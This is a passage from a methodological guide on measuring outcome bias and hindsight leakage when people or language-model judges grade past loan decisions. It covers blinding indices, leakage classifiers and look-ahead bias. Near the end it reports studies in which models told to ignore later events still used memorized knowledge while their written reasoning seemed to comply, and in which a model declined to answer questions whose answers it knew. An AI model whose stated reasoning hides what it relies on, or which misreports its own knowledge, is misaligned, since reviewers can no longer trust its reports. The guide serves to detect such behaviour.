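Riskier decisions reduce the conflict. If each of 20 decisions has a 35 percent chance of a loss, as the rainfall contract does, 10 or more losses happen about 12 percent of the time. A set of different kinds of investments with those odds would not look suspicious. But the findings might not apply to ordinary loans, where losses are rare.

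The tester could also explain that the bank chose these files so that about half ended badly, and that this doesn't reflect the default rate among all such loans. This is honest and makes the stated risk believable again, but it draws attention to the results. Blinded raters don't need the explanation because they see no pattern of defaults, and it would encourage them to guess how each loan ended.

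### Telling raters to ignore the result

A bank's easiest alternative to blinding is to instruct reviewers on the grading form to ignore the result. To find out whether blinding is worth the extra work, the tester can add two groups who read the full files with that instruction, one with files showing repayment and the other with files showing default. If the outcome effect between these groups is as small as the residual outcome bias in the blinded groups, the bank may not need to redact anything.

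The tester should also compare the ratings from both instructed groups with the baseline, because an instruction can raise or lower both groups' averages together. Warnings to language-model judges have had mixed success, so a bank that uses both people and models needs a separate set of these groups for each.

Kneer and Skoczeń didn't test an instruction of this kind, but their three remedies could also be added to a grading form. To make participants imagine other results, the researchers had them read both endings before learning which was true. The table shows the outcome effect for the flood story, in standard deviations.

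| Remedy | Blame without it | Blame with it | Punishment without it | Punishment with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the risk first | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| Reading both endings | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| An expert's figure | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 0.63 |

The effect on negligence was no longer statistically significant after people read both endings or the expert's figure, but it was still 0.46 when they estimated the risk first. Across both stories, reading both endings significantly reduced the effects on negligence and blame, as did reading the expert's figure, but estimating the risk first did not. In the driver story, the effect on blame was 0.68 with an estimate and 0.52 without one.

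The evidence for the expert's figure is a little weaker than it looks in the table, because Kneer and Skoczeń excluded 69 of the 238 people in that flood experiment for reasons such as failing a comprehension question or finishing too quickly, compared with 26 of 195 in the experiment without a remedy. They also mention that Pohl and Hell tried and failed in 1996 to reduce hindsight bias by explaining it to people, so a training session about it is probably not enough.

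The furniture maker's file already includes mild versions of two of these remedies, because it states the default rate and mentions what a default would cost. Most real credit files do neither. Seeing the outcome may therefore affect labels less in the test than in the bank's everyday reviews, which is another reason to include some cases without a stated probability.

A bank might also let reviewers consult a language model. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested something similar with 3,793 British and American adults in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In the outcome-bias part, participants imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport. One route made drivers late 11 percent of the time and the other 15 percent. Participants took the better route, and the passenger either caught the flight or missed it because of a truck. Participants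 then chose a route for the next trip.

Without help, the share of people who chose the worse route was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a caught one. The gap was 10 points among people who had to use a chatbot before answering. There was no significant improvement when the chatbot was optional, or when it asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers. So the advice may have worked by telling people which route to take rather than by making them think more carefully. The equivalent in a credit review would be a model that suggests the grade, and the bank would then have to test that model for outcome bias.

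BIT's experiment measured people's next choice, not their rating of the last one, and BIT did not ask any group to ignore the outcome. People who had to use the chatbot took almost four minutes longer, and only 70 percent of them finished, compared with 94 percent of the group without it. The people who stayed may have been less biased to begin with. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions about those who left, the improvement could shrink substantially or even reverse.

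The same thing can happen in a credit test, because long files and extra questions make people give up. The tester should report how many raters started and finished in each group, and pay enough that nearly all finish. Removing raters afterwards carries a similar risk, as a reviewer of Aiyer and colleagues' paper warned, so attention checks should also come before the ending.

### Real loans

Invented cases may not resemble a bank's own files closely enough, so the tester may need real loans. The tester can't decide which of those default, and the ones that did were probably riskier on average, so they may deserve lower ratings. But the tester can still choose at random which raters are told whether a loan defaulted.

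Suppose reviewers who see the results rate repaid loans 1.8 and defaulted ones 0.6 on average, while reviewers of the blinded files rate them 1.5 and 1.0. Seeing the results widens the gap between repaid and defaulted loans from 0.5 points to 1.2. Some of that 0.7-point increase may be justified, because a default is evidence about facts missing from the file. The 0.5-point gap in the blinded ratings could come from leakage or from real differences in quality. These ratings can't separate the two, so although a real archive can show that blinding changes ratings, it can't easily show how much outcome bias remains.

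It can help to compare cases whose outcomes differ only by luck. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) used this method in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* to study coaches in American professional football. They reasoned that a team that narrowly wins has played about as well as one that narrowly loses, so a coach has no more reason to change strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win.

They described the bias with a simple model. A coach starts with some odds that the current strategy is the right one and updates them using the margin of victory or defeat, which contains all the relevant information. A biased coach then counts the result again, multiplying the odds by a factor *k* greater than 1 after a win and dividing by *k* after a loss. Suppose *k* is 1.5, a biased coach starts at 50 percent, and the margin is too narrow to be informative. The coach's confidence rises to 60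 percent after a win and falls to 40 percent after a loss. An unbiased coach would stay at 50 percent either way.

Lefgren and colleagues first checked whether narrow results were uninformative. Among games decided by six points or fewer, winners were only 1.8 percentage points more likely than losers to win their next game, a difference that was not statistically significant. They then measured how closely coaches kept to their strategy of passing or running with the ball. A team that passed 10 percentage points more than average passed about 1.5 points more than average in its next game after a narrow loss, and 2.5 points more after a narrow win. Coaches also changed their offensive strategy when the defense was to blame for the loss.

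The published version of the study used basketball instead. According to *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a summary from BYU, the researchers' university, coaches changed their starting players after a fourth of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, and these overreactions led to about one extra loss per team each season. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same pattern in basketball and football, although it had weakened over time.

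The nearest financial example is Raphael Flepp's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), which describes about 28,000 yearly observations of large American companies. Boards were 1.9 percentage points less likely to dismiss a chief executive after a barely positive shareholder return than after a barely negative one, roughly halving the risk of dismissal. The difference may not be purely an error of judgment, because a board might dismiss a chief executive to satisfy angry shareholders.

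Ratings are closer to what a bank would measure. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared soccer shots that hit the goalpost and went in with shots from similar positions that hit it and stayed out. The University of Technology Sydney (2019) reports that the data included more than 10,000 shots off the post, and that the players who scored were no better on average than those who didn't. Yet journalists and fans gave the scorers higher ratings, and managers gave them more playing time in the next match.

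A bank that counts a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days late could compare borrowers who paid on day 88 with borrowers who paid on day 92. The decisions to approve these loans should be about equally sound, but only the second group is labeled "default". Reviewers could rate the approvals in both groups, with the outcome shown and with it hidden. Because the approvals should differ little in quality, any gap that remained in the blinded ratings would be much better evidence of leakage than a gap between defaulted and repaid loans in general.

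This comparison works only if nobody can control which side of the 90-day limit a loan falls on. A diligent officer might call every borrower on day 85, so that loans just inside the limit come disproportionately from diligent officers. Warning signs would include an unusually large number of payments just before day 90 and differences between the two groups in the information available at approval.

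Outside events are another source of luck. *The Blame Game*, a *Behavioral Scientist* article by a researcher from the basketball study, uses the opponents' free throws, which a coach can hardly influence. When opponents made 80 percent of them instead of 70 percent, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their starting players. *Does Performance Pressure Accentuate Outcome Bias?* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) used injuries to opposing players and found that luck, especially bad luck, affected whether soccer clubs dismissed their managers. A bank could compare shops on a street closed by a burst water main with similar shops a block away, as long as the officers had no reason to expect the closure.

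These comparisons all need a lot of data. Lefgren and colleagues had 3,368 observations from close games, but their estimate of 1.8 points is still compatible with a true difference of about 5, so narrow wins may have been slightly informative. A small bank may have only a few dozen loans near the 90-day limit. The bank would also learn little from those loans about reactions to large losses, because a borrower who pays two days after the limit costs it almost nothing.

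## Checking whether blinded files reveal the result

To check whether blinded files reveal the result, a tester can search them for common traces of it, ask raters to guess it, and train a classifier to predict it from the text. Comparing the two blinded files in a pair does not show whether a rater could work out the result from their differences, and a real loan has only one file, so there is no pair to compare.

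### Traces of a result

| Trace | Example | How to search for it |
|---|---|---|
| Later documents | An email from collections, sent seven months after approval | List every date in the text and the file properties, and look for any after the decision |
| Changed terms | A new payment schedule or a waived loan condition | Compare the terms in the file with the signed agreement |
| Retrospective wording | "The fund was relying on a single buyer" | Search for past-tense verbs and words such as "failed", "despite" and "ultimately" |
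| Missing pages | Page numbers that jump from 14 to 22 | Count pages, gaps and blacked-out passages, and compare the counts for good and bad results |
| Choice of cases | An archive that holds only closed loans | Compare the files with the full list of approvals from the same period |

Checking dates is a useful first step, but it misses a lot of later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to collect about 39,000 web pages that should have predated 393 forecasting questions. A third of the pages contained later information, and for 41 percent of the questions at least one page revealed the answer. Some sites had updated old pages, while others displayed a wrong date or a sidebar of newer stories. A credit file can have the same problem if it includes a customer profile that updates whenever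 someone opens it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* therefore adds a second check, in which a language model reads each page that passes the date filter and decides whether it contains later information.

El Lahib and colleagues also had a language model score each page from 0 to 4, where 2 meant a weak hint, 3 a strong one and 4 a direct answer. The model's scores matched human scores on 76 percent of 134 pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. The model had the correct answers, which makes subtle hints easier to recognize. A tester could score the documents in a loan file the same way. Whoever searches the files should also know how each loan ended, but the raters should not.

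Details that don't reveal the result individually can reveal it together. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, checked public credit datasets for columns that a lender could not have known when deciding. They used AUC to measure how well columns predicted default. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulted loan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repaid one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. In data from the lending platform Bondora, they found 31 such columns, only one of which had an AUC above 0.95 alone. The other 30 together had an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 columns the lender did know.

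A detail can predict default without being a trace of the outcome. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) lists the fields it treats as leaks in data from another platform, LendingClub. Recoveries, collection fees and late fees clearly belong on the list, but it also includes the loan's grade and interest rate. LendingClub set those before the loan began, so removing them would hide information raters need to judge the decision.

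Changes to a loan's terms can be harder to spot than a late fee. *A Comparison of Modeling Preprocessing Techniques* (2023) removed payment-plan status from LendingClub data as a possible leak, since a borrower on a special plan has probably had trouble paying. In data on American small-business loans, Liashkov and colleagues found that loans with a recorded term in whole years defaulted 3.6 percent of the time, while the rest defaulted 87.7 percent of the time. Loans that ran their full course had terms such as 60 or 84 months, so a term such as 43 months usually meant a default. Redactors would probably leave the term in, because it looks like something the loan officer knew at approval.

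Hindsight is difficult to edit out of a summary because it affects which facts are included, as well as the verbs. In a series of experiments reported in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023), 720 people wrote or edited articles about events. The articles tended to make the known outcome seem more likely, depending partly on whether the writers had information about its causes. The experiments found no evidence that Wikipedia's content policies made a difference, so telling credit staff to write neutrally may not be enough. It is safer to give raters the summary that existed on the day of approval, or no summary.

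Removing documents can also hint at the result. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that severely ill surgical patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. A thick loan file with many blacked-out pages can likewise suggest a default, even if the remaining text reveals nothing. A tester can reduce this problem by cutting every file at the approval date and renumbering the pages.

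The way cases are chosen can reveal the result even when the files are redacted. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if researchers in 2025 use only questions whose answers are already known, this one can appear only if the answer is no. If a bank selects only closed loans, a five-year loan from two years ago must have ended early, through default or early repayment. To avoid this, the tester should choose from all loans approved in a period long enough ago that every loan's scheduled end date has passed.

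### Asking raters to guess

In a guessing test, raters grade the decisions and then guess whether each loan ended well or badly, or say they don't know. They should guess only after grading every file, because asking them earlier would reveal that the files have hidden results and could lead them to look for traces of those results in the remaining files. A language-model judge can guess in a separate session. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, recommend also asking people why they made their guess. In a credit test, the answers could help identify the trace that gave the result away.

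Suppose raters guess the results of 100 blinded files with good outcomes and 100 with bad ones.

| Actual result | Guessed good | Guessed bad | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Bad | 35 | 45 | 20 |

Raters guess "good" for 55 percent of the good-outcome files and 35 percent of the bad-outcome ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the 200 guesses are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is

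0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100),

or about 6 to 34 points. The files almost certainly reveal something about the results, though the amount could be small or large.

Clinical trials use similar tests to check whether patients or doctors can tell who received the real treatment. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index for each group separately:

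*B* = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know".

The index ranges from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. For the loan files, it is (55 − 25)/100 = 0.30 for good outcomes and (45 − 35)/100 = 0.10 for bad ones. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reports that researchers often accept blinding when the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, or between −0.3 and 0.3 under a looser rule. Under the stricter rule, the blinding would be acceptable for loans with bad outcomes but not for those with good ones.

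The two numbers differ because raters guess "good" more often than "bad", 90 times compared with 70. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, but only 2 of the 21 who received a fake version did. The share who guessed "real" differed by only 10 points between the groups, even though the indices were extreme, at 1 and −0.81. Loan raters who assume that every borrower repaid would produce indices of 1 and −1 even if the files revealed nothing about the result.

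Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, therefore recommend comparing how often the two groups make the same guess. They suggest splitting any "don't know" answers equally between the two guesses. For the loan files, this gives 65 percent minus 45 percent, the same 20 points. The result always equals the average of Bang's two indices, so a tester can report it alongside them.

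James and colleagues proposed an older index in 1996. With two possible results and the usual weights for correct, wrong and "don't know" answers, it reduces to

*J* = [1 + *d* + (1 − *d*)(*w* − *e*)/*e*] / 2,

where *d* is the share of all answers that are "don't know", *w* is the share of actual guesses that are wrong, and *e* is the share that would be wrong if guesses were unrelated to results. It is 0 when every guess is right and 1 when everyone answers "don't know" or every guess is wrong. Random guessing without any "don't know" answers gives 0.5.

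In the loan example, *d* is 40/200, or 0.2. Of the 160 actual guesses, 60 are wrong, so *w* is 0.375, and *e* is 0.5. The index is

[1 + 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.375 − 0.5)/0.5] / 2 = 0.50,

exactly what random guessing would produce. The "don't know" answers raise the index by as much as the correct guesses lower it. Without those 40 answers, the same guesses would give 0.375. Petroff and colleagues show how badly this can mislead with an example in which half of each group guesses correctly and the other half answers "don't know". Nobody guesses wrong, but the index is still 0.5.

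"Don't know" is also an unreliable answer, because cautious people may choose it even when they have a good idea of the result. In one heart trial, 29 percent of patients chose it at one site and 72 percent at another. Petroff and colleagues would remove the option. A compromise is to keep it but ask those who choose it for their best guess. In a trial of cholesterol drugs that did this, 48 percent of the undecided patients on the drug and 44 percent of those on the placebo guessed that they had received the drug. These percentages are close, so the patients' first answers seem to have been honest. A language model can give a probability of default instead, which avoids the problem.

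With enough guesses, even a small failure of blinding can be detected. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a technician had made the initial reading of a heart scan. The cardiologists guessed "AI" for 32 percent of the AI readings and 24 percent of the technicians' readings. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues classify this as random guessing, and the James index of 0.68 also suggests that blinding succeeded. But with almost 3,500 answers, the confidence intervals for both of Bang's indices exclude zero, so the blinding worked well but not perfectly.

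### When a guess reflects the rater's verdict

Guessing tests have lost favor in medicine, largely because of an argument by the trial methodologist David Sackett. In *Turning a blind eye* (2004), he wrote that guesses made at the end of a trial reflect both failures of blinding and hunches about which treatment works. In a stroke trial, his clinicians had expected one drug to do better than aspirin, so they tended to assume that patients who did well had received that drug, but aspirin worked better. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials asked for tests of blinding in 2001 but later dropped the request. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* instead asks researchers to describe how they achieved blinding.

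People's own results can strongly affect their guesses about which treatment they received. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed women who had received either a minor fertility procedure or a fake version of it. Among those who guessed at the end, 14 of the 17 who had become pregnant thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not become pregnant. Yet the trials found no evidence that the procedure affected pregnancy.

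In a credit test, raters' opinions of the decision could also influence their guesses about the outcome. A rater who thinks an approval was careless may guess that the loan defaulted, even if they noticed no trace of a default in the file. If careless approvals of real loans do lead to more defaults, these guesses will be right more often than chance, and a tester could mistake the raters' good judgment for leakage.

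Outcome pairs remove this ambiguity because the tester assigns the results at random. A rater who thinks the furniture maker's approval was careless will tend to guess "default" for either version. This can lower the share of "good" guesses, but by the same amount for both results. The 20-point difference must therefore come from chance or from traces of the result in the files.

A trace of the result can still influence a rater's guess by changing their opinion of the decision. A slanted summary might make the loan officer look careless, which might lead the rater to guess that the loan defaulted. That counts as leakage, because the summary would have been different if the borrower had repaid. The rater would explain the guess by citing the officer's carelessness, not the summary's slant, so a tester shouldn't rule out leakage just because the rater can't point to a trace.

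### Guessing the results of real loans

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. If 4 percent of loans default, a rater who always guesses "repaid" is right 96 percent of the time. Suppose traces in the files help a second rater spot two of the four defaults in every 100 loans, but this rater also mistakes four repaid loans for defaults. The second rater is right only 94 percent of the time. Comparing guesses for defaulted and repaid loans reveals the leak, because the second rater guesses "default" for 50 percent of the defaulted loans and about 4 percent of the repaid ones.

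Even that comparison does not prove leakage, because good decisions succeed more often than bad ones. Liashkov and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.768 for Bondora using only information available when the lender decided. Such information can sometimes predict a result almost perfectly. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), forecasts based only on documents filed before a case ended were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always predicting the most common result. But the most confident predictions of a win or loss, which covered about one document in twenty, were right 95 to 97 percent of the time.

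The tester therefore needs an ex ante benchmark, a measure of how well someone can guess the results using only what was known when the bank decided. The best source is a copy of each file from the day of approval. One group of raters guesses the results from those copies, and another group guesses from the redacted files on the same loans. These invented figures show the calculation.

| Files | "Default" guesses for defaulted loans | "Default" guesses for repaid loans | Difference |
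|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-day copies | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Redacted files | 42% | 14% | 28 points |

The raters can legitimately achieve a difference of 15 points, so the best estimate of leakage is the remaining 13. Without this benchmark, a tester would report all 28 points as leakage. With outcome pairs, the benchmark is zero because nothing known at approval distinguishes the two versions.

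The approval-day copies must contain all the ex ante information in the redacted files. If the officer added notes about an earlier site visit a week after approval, those notes could help raters with the redacted files guess better even if the redaction hid the result. A bank without approval-day copies can estimate each loan's risk with a statistical model and compare guesses for defaulted and repaid loans with similar estimated risks. This is less reliable because the model will miss some of what a person can learn from the file, such as a supplier's hesitant reference.

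### Training a classifier on the blinded files

People may overlook a trace of the result that appears in only a few words of each file, but a program can learn to detect it from hundreds of examples. The tester trains a text classifier to predict the actual results from the words in the redacted files, then tests it on files not used in training.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied a similar problem in British employment disputes. They used summaries of the facts that were drawn from final judgments but were supposed to leave out the outcome. They trained classifiers to predict the outcome using 32,030 claims and tested them on 1,128 others. The best classifier scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.51 for legal experts who read the same material. A language model with no training on these cases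 scored 0.47, so asking a model to guess the outcome may miss patterns that a trained classifier can find.

Experts also marked the claims whose summaries seemed to reveal the result, about a quarter of the total. Nearly all of the trained classifiers did better on those claims. A classifier given only 200 suspicious three-word phrases, such as "claimant failed to", scored 0.56. But the list of phrases is questionable, because a language model chose it and two legal reviewers agreed with the model's classifications on only 67 and 53 percent of a sample. One of the phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a type of claim.

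Removing the 200 phrases before training lowered the best classifier's score only from 0.623 to 0.616. Watson and colleagues conclude that the classifier could still find genuine legal signals, but it may also have found traces of the result that were not on the list. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) gives reason to suspect this. It cites a review in which only 12 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions actually predicted them, while many of the others used text that contained the verdict.

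Outcome pairs make a classifier's success much easier to interpret, because no genuine signal could separate the two versions. The classifier gives each blinded file a risk score, and the tester counts how often the default version gets the higher score. Without leakage, this should happen in about half of the pairs. If it happens in 52 of 80 pairs (65 percent) that the classifier has not seen, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 54 to 75 percent, which is good evidence of leakage.

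Both versions of a case must go in the same set, either training or test. If the classifier is trained on the furniture maker's repaid file and tested on its default file, it may wrongly predict repayment because the firm's details match. Enough of these errors could hide a real leak. For real loans, all files on the same borrower should go in the same set. The classifier's accuracy also needs an ex ante benchmark, just as people's guesses do.

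A simple classifier that gives each phrase a weight is a good first choice because the tester can read the phrases with the largest weights. A second classifier can use only page counts, dates and the number of blacked-out passages. The tester should also check that the classifiers can find a leak. Liashkov and colleagues recreate the leaks their checks are supposed to catch, since a check that never finds anything may be broken. A tester could add a collections employee's name to a fifth of the files of loans that defaulted and see whether the phrase classifier detects it. If it doesn't, its failure to find other traces is only weak evidence that there are none.

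A classifier may also find a trace that no rater would notice or use, so its success does not show that the ratings are biased. The tester can still use the traces it finds to improve the redaction rules, and should then repeat the check on new cases, because rules written to remove the phrases found in one set of files may miss different phrases in the next.

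## Checking whether a language model already knows the result

Removing every trace of the result from a file may not blind a language model if the result is in its training data. If a bank asks a model to grade its 2019 decision to lend to a retail chain that went bankrupt in 2020, the chain's name is enough for the model to connect the file with reports of the bankruptcy. Finance researchers call it look-ahead bias when a model's assessment of a past situation draws on later information.

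The risk is low for a borrower like the furniture maker, since the news rarely covers small private firms. It is much higher for listed companies, large corporate loans and well-known funds. If a bank has trained its judge on its own loan records, or lets it search the web, the risk can extend to borrowers of any size.

### Evidence from finance

In an early test, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's stock. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* used each headline twice, once as published and once with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". If the model had memorized what the stocks did next, trading on its judgments should have earned more with the names visible, at least for headlines from before September 2021, when its training data ended. Surprisingly, trading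 with the names visible did not earn more on those headlines.

Simulated trading earned more on the anonymized headlines than on the originals. For headlines collected from the web, the average daily return was 0.31 percent with the anonymized versions and 0.25 percent with the originals. For Thomson Reuters headlines about large companies, the returns were 0.14 percent and 0.11 percent. Only the Thomson Reuters difference was clearly significant (*p* = 0.017). Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's general knowledge about companies hurt its reading of the headlines more than any memory of returns helped. They call this interference the distraction effect. A credit judge could similarly grade a loan to a famous company by the company's reputation instead of the loan file.

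Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for answers that required knowledge of later events. They gave Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 earnings calls (where executives discuss results with investors) from September to November 2019. They told it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available at the time of the call. The model mentioned COVID-19, a term that did not yet exist, in 6.8 percent of its answers, compared with 12.2 percent without the instruction about timing. A model with this weakness, if used to judge credit decisions, might criticize a loan officer for ignoring the risk of a pandemic in 2019.

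The most detailed measurements come from Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*. They asked GPT-4o for economic figures and prices, giving it only a name and a date. Its answers for the daily close of the S&P 500 stock index were off by an average of 0.61 percent for dates before its October 2023 training cutoff and 16.87 percent for later dates. Over roughly the decade before the cutoff, its average error for month-end share prices was 3.2 percent for the largest companies and 15.2 percent for the smallest.

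Newer models show the same pattern. *MemTrial* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 mini and found that they recalled asset-class returns from before their training cutoffs but hardly any from after. But all of this research concerns forecasts, prices and the tone of news. It doesn't show how much remembering a default lowers a model's grade for the decision to lend, so a bank has to test the model it uses for grading.

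### Asking the model what it remembers

The quickest check is to ask for the result without providing the file. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They then added the probabilities it assigned to the two definite answers:

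recall score = *P*(up) + *P*(down).

A score near 1 means the model responds with high confidence that it knows the result, and a score near 0 means it responds that it doesn't. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Kodak's shares rose roughly 318 percent that day, after news of a government loan.

For a loan, the question could be: "Did this company default on any of its debt between March 2020 and March 2021? Answer only from what you recall. If you do not recall, answer 'unknown'." If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, "no" 0.10 and "unknown" 0.30, its recall score is 0.70, the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities. When a commercial service doesn't report probabilities, the tester can ask 50 times in separate sessions and count the answers. In another session, the tester should give the model the redacted file, without the company's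 name, and ask which company it describes and what happened to it.

A high score shows that the model is confident, but it may still not know the result. The tester should therefore compare how often the model answers "yes" for companies that defaulted and for similar companies that didn't, as in the guessing tests for human raters. Gao and colleagues made a comparable check and found that the direction the model recalled predicted the next day's return only when its recall score was high.

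A model that recalls defaults nobody could have predicted from the file knows the results, but that knowledge may not affect its grades. When Gao and colleagues had the model read headlines, a one-step improvement in its verdict predicted a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day. For companies and dates with a recall score one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. This suggests that the model used its memory as well as the headlines. The extra effect was no longer statistically significant in 2024, after the model's training cutoff, but recall scores were close to zero for nearly every company that year, so there was little variation to compare.

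A bank can similarly check whether its language model rates defaulted loans further below repaid ones when it recalls the outcomes than when it doesn't. But famous defaults may have been worse lending decisions, so a wider gap would justify further tests but wouldn't prove that memory caused it.

If the model recalls nothing, the tester learns much less than if it recalls the result. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a different question might bring out the same knowledge, so a recall test shows only the minimum that the model knows. Their example is not very convincing. When they supplied the two previous months' prices, GPT-4o's average error for Apple's share price before the cutoff fell from 36 to 6 percent. But the error also fell from 15 to 4 percent for prices after the cutoff, which the model could not remember but could estimate by staying close to the prices supplied.

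Their experiment with an artificial cutoff is better evidence. They told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked about economic growth in each quarter. When this rule appeared only in the model's standing instructions, it correctly identified whether growth exceeded 2.5 percent in 98.0 percent of the later quarters it answered, about the same as for earlier quarters. When they repeated the rule in the question itself, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so its refusals did not show that it lacked the answers.

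A model can also use what it remembers without mentioning it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to ignore later events still did better on questions from before their cutoffs, even when their written reasoning seemed to follow the instruction. Telling a judge to ignore everything after the approval date is therefore a poor substitute for blinding.

### Comparing cases before and after the cutoff

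A model's training data cannot include a default that happened after the training cutoff. If the model's grades differ more between repaid and defaulted loans when the outcomes came before the cutoff than when they came after, memorized outcomes may be the reason.

A simple comparison of a model's accuracy on earlier and later questions is an unreliable test for memorization, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that had all been settled after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorized an answer. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which an auditor would normally read as a sign of memorization. The models probably did better because they legitimately knew more about the period just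 after their cutoffs than about later periods.

A tester can also fail to notice that a model remembers results. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot show how much memory has raised them, however many questions the tester uses. If a model scores equally well on questions from before and after the cutoff, it may remember nothing, or it may remember a lot but have faced harder questions from before the cutoff.

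Market conditions cause the same problem. Defaults may be easier to foresee in a recession than in a good year, so a wider gap in one period could reflect real differences between the loans. A control can help, such as an older model whose training data end before any of the results. These invented figures show the average rating of repaid loans minus the average rating of defaulted loans.

| Judge | Results before the bank's model's cutoff | Results after it | Change |
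|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| An older model | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The older model can't have memorized any of the results, so its change of 0.1 points reflects differences between the periods. That leaves 0.3 points as the estimated effect of memory. If the older model is too weak to tell good loans from bad ones, its gap will be small in both periods, so the estimate for memory will be too high.

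Another approach is to compare results from just before and just after the cutoff. A sudden narrowing of the gap there points to memory, because economic conditions usually change gradually but the model's memory should stop at the cutoff. In practice, the narrowing may be more gradual, because training data contain few articles about the last weeks before the cutoff and the press may have predicted a default that came soon after it.

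In the closest test on credit, *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found no clear sign that GPT-4o mini remembered the results. The model read earnings calls and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company within a year. If it had remembered actual downgrades, its estimates should have been better for calls before its October 2023 cutoff than for later ones. They were about equally good, and the same was true of downgrades within three months, which, for the earlier calls, were more likely to have happened before the cutoff. By Zhang and Stadie's argument, this doesn't rule out memory, because the earlier downgrades may have been harder to predict.

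Even a faint memory of a surprising result can greatly reduce a model's error. Suppose a model with no memory of the result would put a borrower's chance of default at 20 percent, and the borrower defaults. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If a faint memory moves the estimate halfway to the truth, to 60 percent, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.16. Defaults on sound loans are surprising, and a model is more likely to remember the well-publicized ones, so those need the closest checks.

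A model's training cutoff date is often uncertain. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) considers stated cutoffs too vague and recommends using only periods after the model's release. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) leaves a gap of 19 to 35 months between the stated cutoffs and its first forecasting questions. A tester should also confirm that the model cannot search the web and that nobody has trained it further.

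The safest option is to have the judge grade each decision before anyone knows the result. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this with economic statistics, collecting the models' estimates before the official release. A bank could store a grade on the day it approves a loan and later compare the grades of repaid and defaulted loans. For a one-year loan this takes a year, and the bank may have replaced its judge by then.

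Some researchers avoid the wait by training models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares a model trained on text up to the previous year with the latest version of the same model, which was trained on later text too. Trading on headlines returned 0.283% with the earlier version and 0.330% with the latest. Some of that gain may come from better reading ability after more training. Sarkar and Vafa warn that old text can contain hindsight if someone selected it later, for example by keeping only articles about companies that survived. These models make good controls, but a bank can't assume that its own, much larger judge would give the same grades.

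### Masking the company and testing the mask

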